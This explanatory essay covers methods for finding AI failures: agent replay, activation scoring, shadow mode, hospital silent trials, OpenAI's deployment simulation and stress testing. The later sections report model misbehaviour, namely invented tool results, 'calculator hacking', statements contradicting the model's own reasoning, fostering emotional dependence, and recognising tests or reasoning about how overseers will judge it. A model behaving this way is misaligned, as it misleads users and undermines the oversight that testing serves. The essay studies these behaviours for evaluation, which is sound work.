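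Successful runs were just as hard to reproduce. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. So if a failed task succeeds after a developer changes something, or a successful one fails, the developer can't assume that the change was responsible.

They got better results by restoring the recorded run up to a suspicious step and giving the agents an instruction based on what seemed to be wrong there. One such attempt repaired 20.15% of the failures. A similar attempt at a randomly chosen step, without the evidence about what was wrong, repaired 3.73%. The experiment can't separate the benefit of finding the right step from that of the instruction, because the more successful method had both.

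These replays also depended on the outside world. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the agents' request in the original run but refused it in the replay because there had been too many requests. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by simulating everything, but this meant they tested only an artificial office.

Wang and colleagues changed runs by a coding agent and graded the resulting code with each task's own tests. One correction at the step their model had diagnosed turned 50.3% of 298 failures into successes. With up to five corrections, the figure was 67.1%. The three studies look at similar questions, but their percentages are not comparable:

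| Study | Failures | Change allowed | Success after the change | Allowance for luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canale and Soulis | 62 recurring failures in a simulated office | One action, without written advice | 55.8% of attempts, for the highest-scoring model | Subtracted 4.5 points for success after the original action |
| Luan and colleagues | 536 failures on web tasks | An instruction at one step | 20.15% of failures | Compared with 3.73% at a random step |
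| Wang and colleagues | 298 failures on coding tasks | One correction at a diagnosed step | 50.3% of failures | Required a second replay to succeed too |

The diagnosers also had different information. Wang and colleagues showed their model which tests the agent's code had failed, while Canale and Soulis withheld the reason for failure.

The number of runs that replay requires limits how widely investigators can search for a cause. The failures in *ReplayRCA* averaged 66 steps. Trying three different corrections at every step, with five continuations each, would take 990 continuations for a single failure, not counting those that keep the original action. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a program to predict which steps are worth replaying. On types of run that were not in its training data, its top five choices included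 93% of the steps that replay would have ranked highest. Five random choices included about 45%, which suggests that many of these runs were short. The program may therefore do less well on long runs.

Wang and colleagues shorten the failed run so that investigators have fewer steps to examine. They remove steps, replay the rest and keep the shorter version only if the code fails exactly the same tests. The median failed run had 129 steps, and 8 were enough to reproduce the failure. One run of 103 steps failed 14 tests. The first two shortened versions failed only five of those tests, so Wang and colleagues rejected both. A third version, with 12 steps, failed all 14.

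### An action that repairs a run may not reveal the cause

Engineers might have improved the outcome of the Tempe crash by changing Uber's limit on braking, without fixing the error in predicting the woman's path.

Canale and Soulis make the same distinction for agents. If an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a diagnoser can repair the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment. Both repairs count as successes, but only the first corrects the step where the error began. Correcting the payment would not stop the agent from making the same mistake with the next customer.

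One of their real cases shows how far diagnoses of the same failure can differ. An agent took 44 steps to handle a customer's late deliveries, and the checker reported that the email to him was missing or incomplete. The agent had sent him an email at step 43, so presumably it lacked something he needed to know. The 13 diagnosers gave these answers:

| Step changed | Replacement | Diagnosers | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action | Causal repair |
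|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The new email repaired the run most reliably, so the old email was almost certainly part of the problem. But this doesn't explain why the agent wrote an inadequate email. When the program restarted the run at step 42 with the original refund, the agent had to write the email again, and it succeeded in three of five attempts. The bad email may therefore have been partly due to chance. Five attempts are too few to be sure, since chance could easily account for the difference between one success and three.

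The order lookup at step 34 is harder to interpret. It may have given the agent a fact it needed for the email, or it may have led the agent to take different steps that happened to work. Cha and colleagues make the related point that the measured effect of a step depends on how the investigator changes it. Deleting a step, correcting it and replacing it with a search for more information can give three different answers about how much the step mattered.

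Agents can succeed on a later attempt even though nothing has been repaired. Luan and colleagues describe a task that asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The agents failed because the pages they retrieved did not contain the weather records. In a later attempt, they still had no records but answered 30%, which they said was based on general historical patterns. The benchmark marked this guess as correct. It scored two other versions as failures, although they were more honest and reported that they could not find the answer.

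Many failures also have no single cause. When Wang and colleagues inserted one fault into successful coding runs, only 35.7% of the runs failed, so an agent can often recover from a mistake or finish in spite of it. Faults in tool calls, logic or code edits made the run fail 44% to 50% of the time, while faults in the information available to the agent did so only 6.7% of the time. In a separate test, certain pairs of faults made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either fault alone. If a run contains two such faults, correcting either one might repair it, so an investigator who stops at the first successful correction will record only one of the two causes.

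A careful catalogue entry would therefore list the change that repaired the run, how often that change worked, and how often the original action worked from the same point. Any claim about the underlying cause would be kept separate. For the bad email, the evidence supports an entry such as "sends incomplete emails after calculating refunds" much better than one that gives a reason for the error.

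### Evidence from inside the model

So far, these replays have changed what the agent did. An investigator who wants to know why the agent acted as it did can also examine the model's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it works.

Naagarajan and Streif recorded an agent's activations just before each action while it served simulated airline and retail customers. They calculated the average pattern in successful runs, then scored each other run by the step farthest from that average. The method needs runs known to have succeeded, but no examples of failure.

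The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen failed run would score higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. Scores based on the activations gave 78.7%, compared with 71.6% for counting the steps and 55.1% for comparing the run's text with that of successful runs. A language model asked to judge whether each run had failed did no better than guessing.

The test included only 64 successful runs, so the figure for activations could reasonably be anywhere from 71% to 86%. It was much lower, at 62.4%, for a smaller set of failures in which no tool had reported an error, which is where developers most need other evidence.

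A high score shows that the model was in an unusual state, but not what was unusual about it. The score combines thousands of activations into one number, which could rise because the agent misunderstood a policy, the customer made a strange request or the run was long. When Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for transcript length, the 78.7% fell to 67.9%. In runs where the agent gave up, none of the methods they tested, including those that used activations, located the error better than always naming the last step.

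To explain an error through a model's activations, researchers have to find activations that represent something specific, change them and check that the behaviour changes as expected. The experiment Olah cited, in which researchers blinded a game-playing agent to one type of enemy by removing certain features, came close to this standard. If an agent used the wrong refund policy, researchers would need to identify the activations involved in choosing a policy. They could then restart the run just before the choice, alter only those activations and see whether the agent picked the current policy.

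Such a test could show why the agent chose the outdated policy, which replacing the payment can't do. It would still need repeated attempts and a comparison with unaltered replays, since the agent might have chosen correctly on a second try anyway. Naagarajan and Streif's score raises many false alarms when failures are rare, so they recommend using it for the more modest purpose of deciding which runs people should review first.

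## What can be learned by running a system before it is given control?

Replay helps investigators explain an error after it has happened. Developers would rather find errors before a system can harm anyone, and one way is to run it in shadow mode while a person does the job. In a car, it works like this:

1. The software receives the same camera images that it would receive if it were driving.
2. It works out how to steer and brake. The car records these commands but doesn't carry them out.
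3. A program compares the commands with what the driver did at the same moment.
4. Engineers review the disagreements.

Suppose a driver passes under a bridge at 40 mph where the software would have braked hard. An engineer who watches the recording may find that the software mistook the bridge's shadow for an obstacle. She can add this error to the catalogue even though the car never braked.

Reviewing the disagreements takes the most work. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, and the software disagrees with the driver once an hour, the fleet produces 100,000 disagreements a day. An engineer who spends a minute on each can review 480 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing them all would take more than 200 engineers. In practice, the developer has to choose which disagreements to examine, and errors outside that selection stay out of the catalogue.

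### Tesla's customers as test drivers

Tesla runs shadow mode in its customers' cars. When the company first described the idea, Teslarati reported that the cars would log each time Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted, and compare that with what actually happened. Tesla later told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that hundreds of thousands of cars were testing its technology this way, according to a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International. Tesla said it could compare the software with "how drivers actually drive".

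Tesla also uses shadow mode to collect training data. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, said in a 2021 talk that the data for a new version of Autopilot had gone through seven rounds of shadow mode, resulting in a million ten-second videos.

Nearly all of this comes from Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* (2017) reported on data that a hacker had extracted from his own car, which showed outsiders some of the features running in the background. The data are some evidence that the tests took place, but they don't show how many errors the tests detected, and independent figures are hard to find.

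Tesla relied on other evidence when it asked European regulators to approve its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard sets out the safety case, and its overview doesn't describe any of the studies as a shadow-mode study. The main studies compare cars under the system's control with manually driven cars. Tesla concedes that these comparisons don't control for traffic, weather or time of day, so the results may partly reflect drivers switching the system on when the driving was easier. Shadow mode could avoid that problem, because the software runs wherever the driver goes. But it can't produce a collision rate for the software, because the driver is controlling the car.

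### Silent trials in hospitals

Medical researchers call the same method a silent trial. An AI tool makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, and the researchers hide the predictions from the doctors. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes a major gap in the evidence on how medical AI performs in the particular places that use it, and silent trials could help fill that gap.

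Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some infants with it need surgery and others recover on their own, but doctors may need several years of repeat scans, and sometimes painful tests, to find out which. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at a Toronto children's hospital of a neural network that tried to predict the need for surgery from a single ultrasound examination.

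On stored images, the network gave a kidney that needed surgery a higher score than one that didn't in 90% of comparisons. The researchers then ran it silently from August to December 2020, on 523 sets of images from 150 patients. The figure fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. At the researchers' chosen cut-off, the network predicted surgery in every case, including the 387 in which the child didn't need it.

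Kwong and colleagues first suspected that differences in the patients were the cause, because the new patients were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blocked kidney on the right side. Giving the network each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the figure to only 51%. The main cause was the file format, which would not affect a surgeon's decision to operate. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to 85%.

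The 85% is slightly too high, because the researchers had used the same images to find the remedy. They therefore retrained the network and ran a second silent trial on 711 new sets of images, where the figure was 91%. At the chosen cut-off, the network caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but also flagged 46% of those that didn't.

Silent trials are usually short. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that silent trials of tools that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate lasted 4.4 months on average. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a recent silent trial in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 35% chance of never appearing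 in a trial of that size.

The quality of silent trials also varies. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review by the university's researchers, who found huge differences in how hospitals run them and no formal guidelines. Some trials reported measures of little use to doctors, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), another review, also found that the methods are not yet standardised. Until they are, it will be hard to combine the results of different trials in one catalogue.

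### When the person and the machine disagree

A disagreement between the network and the surgeon doesn't show which was wrong. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if surgeons eventually operated on it, and they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. If a surgeon operated unnecessarily on a kidney that the network had correctly predicted would recover, the trial would record the prediction as an error.

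Agreement between software and human drivers can also mislead. Software that has learned from drivers who roll through stop signs will roll through them too, so comparing it with those drivers would turn up nothing to review.

Engineers can sometimes compare the software's output with later events instead of with a person's. *Sure about that?*, an anonymous post on a Tesla owners' forum, describes a test in which the software predicts that another car will cut in, and a program checks a few seconds later whether it did. This works well for predictions but not for decisions, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had braked. Mullainathan's team faced the same problem in its study of bail decisions.

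### Errors that appear only when the system is in control

In shadow mode, a system's choices don't affect what happens next. Suppose a car's software plans a path half a degree to the left of the driver's. At 30 mph, a car on that path would drift sideways by about five inches a second, or three feet in eight seconds, enough to take most cars out of their lane. But the driver keeps the car in the middle, so the log shows only a tiny difference between the two paths. The software might correct the drift if it were driving, but engineers need closed-loop replay or a real drive to find out.

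People also behave differently when they can see a machine's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial that hid an AI system's findings from radiologists. This protected patients by removing the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, but it also meant the trial couldn't measure how often the system would have misled a radiologist. Similarly, a shadow-mode test in Tempe would not have revealed that Uber's operator would stop watching the road, because she would have been driving.

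For this reason, *AI as an intervention* (2025) treats a silent trial as a way to choose and improve a model before a controlled trial, which can measure whether patients do better when doctors use the model.

### Old conversations, new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for language models that resembles shadow mode but uses recorded inputs. Before releasing a new model, the company gives it real conversations that people had with the previous one and has it write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe five steps:

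1. **Sample.** Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Generate.** Have the new model write the next reply.
3. **Audit.** Use an automated system to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. **Forecast.** Add any new kinds to the list, write fixed grading instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
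5. **Check.** After the release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

A hospital can't test a newly hired nurse this way, by having her respond to 200,000 of last year's patients before her first shift.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out business customers, conversations with attached files and API traffic. The results therefore apply more to ordinary chat than to agents.

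They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to work in the background. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a blind test. For the earlier releases, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. They publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, so OpenAI could not have used the new forecasts to decide whether to release it. However, the researchers say that none of them looked at the production data until the next day, which prevented them from adjusting the forecasts to fit the results.

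### Successes and failures of the forecasts

The method did best at predicting whether a category of harmful content would become more or less common from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues looked at cases in which the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of them, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests.

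These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast of GPT-5.4. Three of the older tests' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed those tests, so the tests predicted no change. Excluding the extremism cases would narrow the gap considerably, to nine out of ten for the simulation and seven out of ten for the older tests.

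The older tests also had a different purpose. They consist of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company made them deliberately difficult. They can show whether a model handles hard cases better than its predecessor did, but they are understandably worse at predicting a model's behavior in ordinary use.

The simulation also forecasts actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows three of the better GPT-5.4 forecasts and three of the worse ones, per 100,000 replies:

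| Misbehaviour | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
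| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation suggested that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

That simple assumption was hard to beat in general. Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would forecast rates better than the previous model's rates did. They scored both methods in every category with this formula:

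score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of replies and *K* is the number that contained the misbehaviour. A lower score means the actual count was less surprising given the forecast.

The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To see whether the average could be due to chance, the researchers swapped the two methods' scores in every possible combination of categories. The simulation did at least as well as its actual result in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so the test does not support their prediction. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the deficit, because the simulation's loss on untrue facts roughly cancelled its gain on tool results, and the other 17 categories nearly cancelled one another.

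The simulation did better where rates had changed a lot. It was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that the large changes matter most for release decisions. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so it can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the others.

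The simulation also forecast rates better than the older tests in six of nine categories. The difference narrowly met the usual standard for significance (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected a mistake in the older tests' estimates after seeing the outcomes. They therefore say this result should not count as confirmation.

OpenAI was assessing its own method, using its own models as graders and private conversations that outsiders can't examine. The researchers published the failures, including a copying error that had favoured their method until they corrected it, but readers of shorter accounts could easily miss these. OpenAI's announcement compares the simulation with the old rates only for the categories that changed a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% without mentioning the result for unchanged rates or the error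 on calculator hacking.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by having GPT-5.4 continue real conversations that people had had with it. The conversations now matched, so any remaining difference from the production rate had to come from the replay environment. They also compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations, which showed the effect of the change in conversations.

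The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect replay environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main problem was software, because they generated the replies with a different system from the one that serves the public. Similarly, in the kidney trial, a difference in file format did more damage than the difference between the patients.

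OpenAI says it has since fixed the problem. This is encouraging because engineers can correct software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But Williams and colleagues don't report repeating the GPT-5.4 forecast with the corrected system, so we don't yet know whether the fix improves the forecasts.

Conversations still change in ways that affect the forecasts. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users were not the only cause. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

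Like shadow mode, the simulation stops after the new model writes one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. If the model encouraged a lonely person to depend on it, the replay would contain the first such message but not the weeks that followed. In early experiments, the researchers simulated several exchanges and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they were only estimating rates of misbehaviour in single replies.

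### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model is also less likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test than an invented one. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so the developer underestimates how often it will misbehave. OpenAI says that such evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of tests for misbehaviour.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used the model to search its written reasoning for statements that its conduct was being tested. Finally, they looked for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how the model's overseers will check or judge it.

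| Source of the conversations | Separate copy called it a test | Reasoning mentioned a test of conduct | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests of conduct | 99.99–100% | 1.20–26.80% | 61.87–76.03% |
| Traditional tests of ability | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The separate copy seems to have recognised the traditional tests mainly by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py". A model that recognises a test when asked also may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 identified nearly every mathematics competition question as a test, but it reasoned about oversight in only about 1.5% of them.

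The similarity between replayed and real conversations is strong evidence that replay gives the model few extra clues that it is being tested. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment. A new model has to continue another model's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4 mentioned being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies on the older conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use.

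A model could still recognise a test without writing that down. Several of the 20 categories also depend on what the model writes down, because the grader needs the model's reasoning to tell a deliberate falsehood from an honest mistake. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that trend continues, the same grading instructions will miss more misbehaviour in each new model, and the forecast and the later check could agree even though both are too low.

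### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the developer often can't restore the files and websites that the agent used. The developer also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, since the model might delete files or leak information, the kind of harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issued a command, this model wrote the result that the real tool would probably have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent, and gave the tool-playing model four aids:

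- the transcript of the original run, so that it could give the same answer to the same command
- a copy of the code as it had stood at the time, in which it could execute some commands for real
- a database of past commands and their results
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything

A language model judged the realism of the simulations by trying to pick the real continuation of each run from a pair, one real and one simulated. Without the aids, it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

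This shows that the simulation looked realistic, but its results could still be wrong. A judge that reads only transcripts could miss hidden state of the kind that Liu and Lu found. In a second, more informative test, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself. It misbehaved about as often as it had in real use, with the difference just about within the margin of error. They also forecast that its successor, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's actual behavior.

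### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could be used instead. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 of chats by people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

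That is useful for a free collection of conversations with much older models. An outsider usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the categories of dishonesty and similar conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, so it may be a worse guide to how people use other companies' models or agents.

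### New and rare kinds of misbehaviour

The forecasts concern kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI had already listed. The method relies on the automated audit in its third step to find new kinds, and there is little evidence that the audit can do this. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have detected calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. But this was the only important new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT data, and it was relatively easy to detect because it was fairly common.

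They also audited GPT-5.4's real conversations after the release and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about three of every 100,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They have not tested this assumption across different kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disastrous failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Larger samples would help, but the researchers suggest choosing conversations that make a failure more likely and then correcting the estimate for that choice. This could still miss a failure that depends on something only the new model can do, because nobody would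 have asked the old model to do it.

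## How much does deliberate search find, and how much stays unseen?

To find rare failures without waiting for them to happen, engineers build a simulation in which a program controls the other cars, the pilots or the users. The program then searches for whatever makes the system fail.

### The likeliest path to a collision

A tester can easily make a simulated car crash by having another car swerve into its lane at the last moment, which no software could avoid. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) wanted to find failures that might really happen, so in *Adaptive Stress Testing* they searched for the most probable sequence of events that ends in one.

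They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects when aircraft may collide and tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The search worked like this:

1. Place two simulated aircraft on courses that are likely to bring them close together, using a statistical model of American radar data.
2. Every second, pick a random seed, which determines how the pilots turn, climb or change speed when they have no instruction to follow.
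3. Let the prototype issue its instructions. The simulated pilots obey after five seconds.
4. Stop when the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near-collision, or after 50 steps. Score the run.
5. Repeat 2,000 times. Return more often to openings that led to high scores, but keep trying new ones.

The score has two parts:

score = (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>T</sub>) + result

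Here *p*<sub>t</sub> measures how probable the pilots' manoeuvres were at step *t*. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so an improbable manoeuvre lowers the score. The result is a fixed bonus if there is a near-collision, and otherwise minus the closest distance between the aircraft. A miss by 600 feet therefore gives a higher result than a miss by 6,000, which guides the search towards near-collisions. Once the program has found one, it looks for a more probable one. It saves the seeds so that engineers can replay the run exactly.

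Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions and found near-collisions from 18 of them. In a separate comparison, random simulation with the same computing time found none. In one near-collision, an aircraft was told to climb but passed below the other during the five seconds before its pilot responded. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft.

With three aircraft, the search succeeded from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these runs, every aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two, and the prototype gave all three the same climb rate to follow. They converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, so finding it is good evidence that the method finds real errors, but not that it finds errors the developers had missed.

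The 18% is not the chance of a near-collision in flight, because the program started from dangerous positions and looked for the worst continuation. For the other 82 searches, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the starting position was safe or the program had missed a near-collision.

The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the program for finding runs in which only one of them failed. They examined 27,000 runs in each direction and found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X waits longer before it alerts the pilots, which avoids needless alerts but occasionally leaves too little time. In ordinary simulations, ACAS X had reduced the risk of a near-collision by 17% to 54%, so an engineer who looked only at the overall rate would not have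 noticed these cases.

### Making rare crashes common

Adaptive stress testing produces examples but not a failure rate. To estimate a rate, engineers can use importance sampling, in which they make dangerous events more common than they really are and then correct for it. Each run gets a weight:

*w* = probability of the run in real traffic ÷ probability of the run in the test

If *n* runs produce *k* failures, the estimate is:

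failure rate ≈ (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>) ÷ *n*

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one in 10,000 real trips, and engineers raise this to one in ten simulated trips. Trips with a cut-in are then 1,000 times too common, so each gets a weight of 0.001. If the self-driving car crashes on 40 of 10,000 simulated trips, always after a cut-in, those crashes count as 0.04 of a crash, which is a rate of four per million trips. Without the extra cut-ins, the engineers would have needed about ten million simulated trips to see 40 crashes. Because the number of crashes varies by chance, the true rate could be anywhere between about 2.8 and 5.2 per million.

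The estimate can go badly wrong if the software has another weakness that the engineers didn't make more common. Suppose the car also crashes in 20 of every million trips because low sun blinds its camera. The true rate is now 24 in a million. But there is a better than 80% chance that 10,000 runs will include no such crash, in which case the engineers will still report four in a million, with the same narrow range of uncertainty. If one such crash occurs, it has a weight of about one, and the estimate jumps to more than 100 in a million.

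In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to whole stretches of traffic. They trained simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous move and which one. In normal traffic nearly every moment is harmless, and a program learns nothing from it, so they removed the harmless moments from the training data. In one experiment this meant discarding 99.3% of the steps. They then tested a simulated self-driving car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway:

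| | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs simulated | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per million runs, before weighting | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. Few teams could carry out 234 million ordinary runs, so this is unusually good evidence that the correction works. Feng and colleagues also had a real car drive on two empty test tracks and react to simulated traffic. They needed only 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision.

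A test that produces more crashes isn't necessarily better. One version of the training produced traffic that made the car crash more often, but the weighted estimate came out too low. The successful version varied only the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road. Feng and colleagues suggested adding weather and other conditions later.

### A driving test for software

Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposed test that outsiders could run on any self-driving car without access to its code. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an examination of specific skills, followed by long drives through simulated traffic to look for failures that nobody has predicted.

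In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the test to Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that researchers often use. It passed six of 14 skills. It avoided a collision in all 50 cases where a pedestrian crossed at a crosswalk, but collided in 79% of the 33 cases where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Eight years earlier, Uber's software had also failed to allow for people away from a crosswalk.

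In simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The drives also revealed errors the researchers had not known about. For example, the car stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts. The researchers reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

Deliberate search succeeded completely here, from discovery to repair, but the target was easy. Ordinary simulation will expose many of the errors of a car that crashes every 330 miles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also tested a Tesla on a real track, where it passed the only two skills they tested, but they meant this only to show that the method was practical.

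### Rare answers from a language model

Developers of language models can automate the search by having one model write prompts, a second answer them, and a program grade the answers. This is called automated auditing, or automated red-teaming when the prompts are hostile. Williams and colleagues' audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in replayed conversations, whereas red-teaming models usually invent their prompts.

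An audit of 1,000 prompts may produce no harmful answers, but the public will send the model millions of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the risk at that larger scale. Because a model's answers vary, a prompt that produced no harmful answer in the audit may still have a small chance of producing one next time. The paper calls this chance the elicitation probability.

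The formula for seeing an error at least once in *n* reruns also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer to *n* prompts, except that each prompt has its own probability:

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>n</sub>)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

A few prompts are usually much more dangerous than the rest, and a larger collection is likely to include a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the worst prompt tends to become more dangerous in a regular way. Each time the number of prompts increases tenfold, −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by about the same factor. They estimate this factor from the ten most dangerous prompts in their sample and extend the line. In the invented example below, the sample contains 1,000 prompts and the factor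 is two-thirds:

| Prompts | −ln *p* for the worst prompt | Chance that it produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
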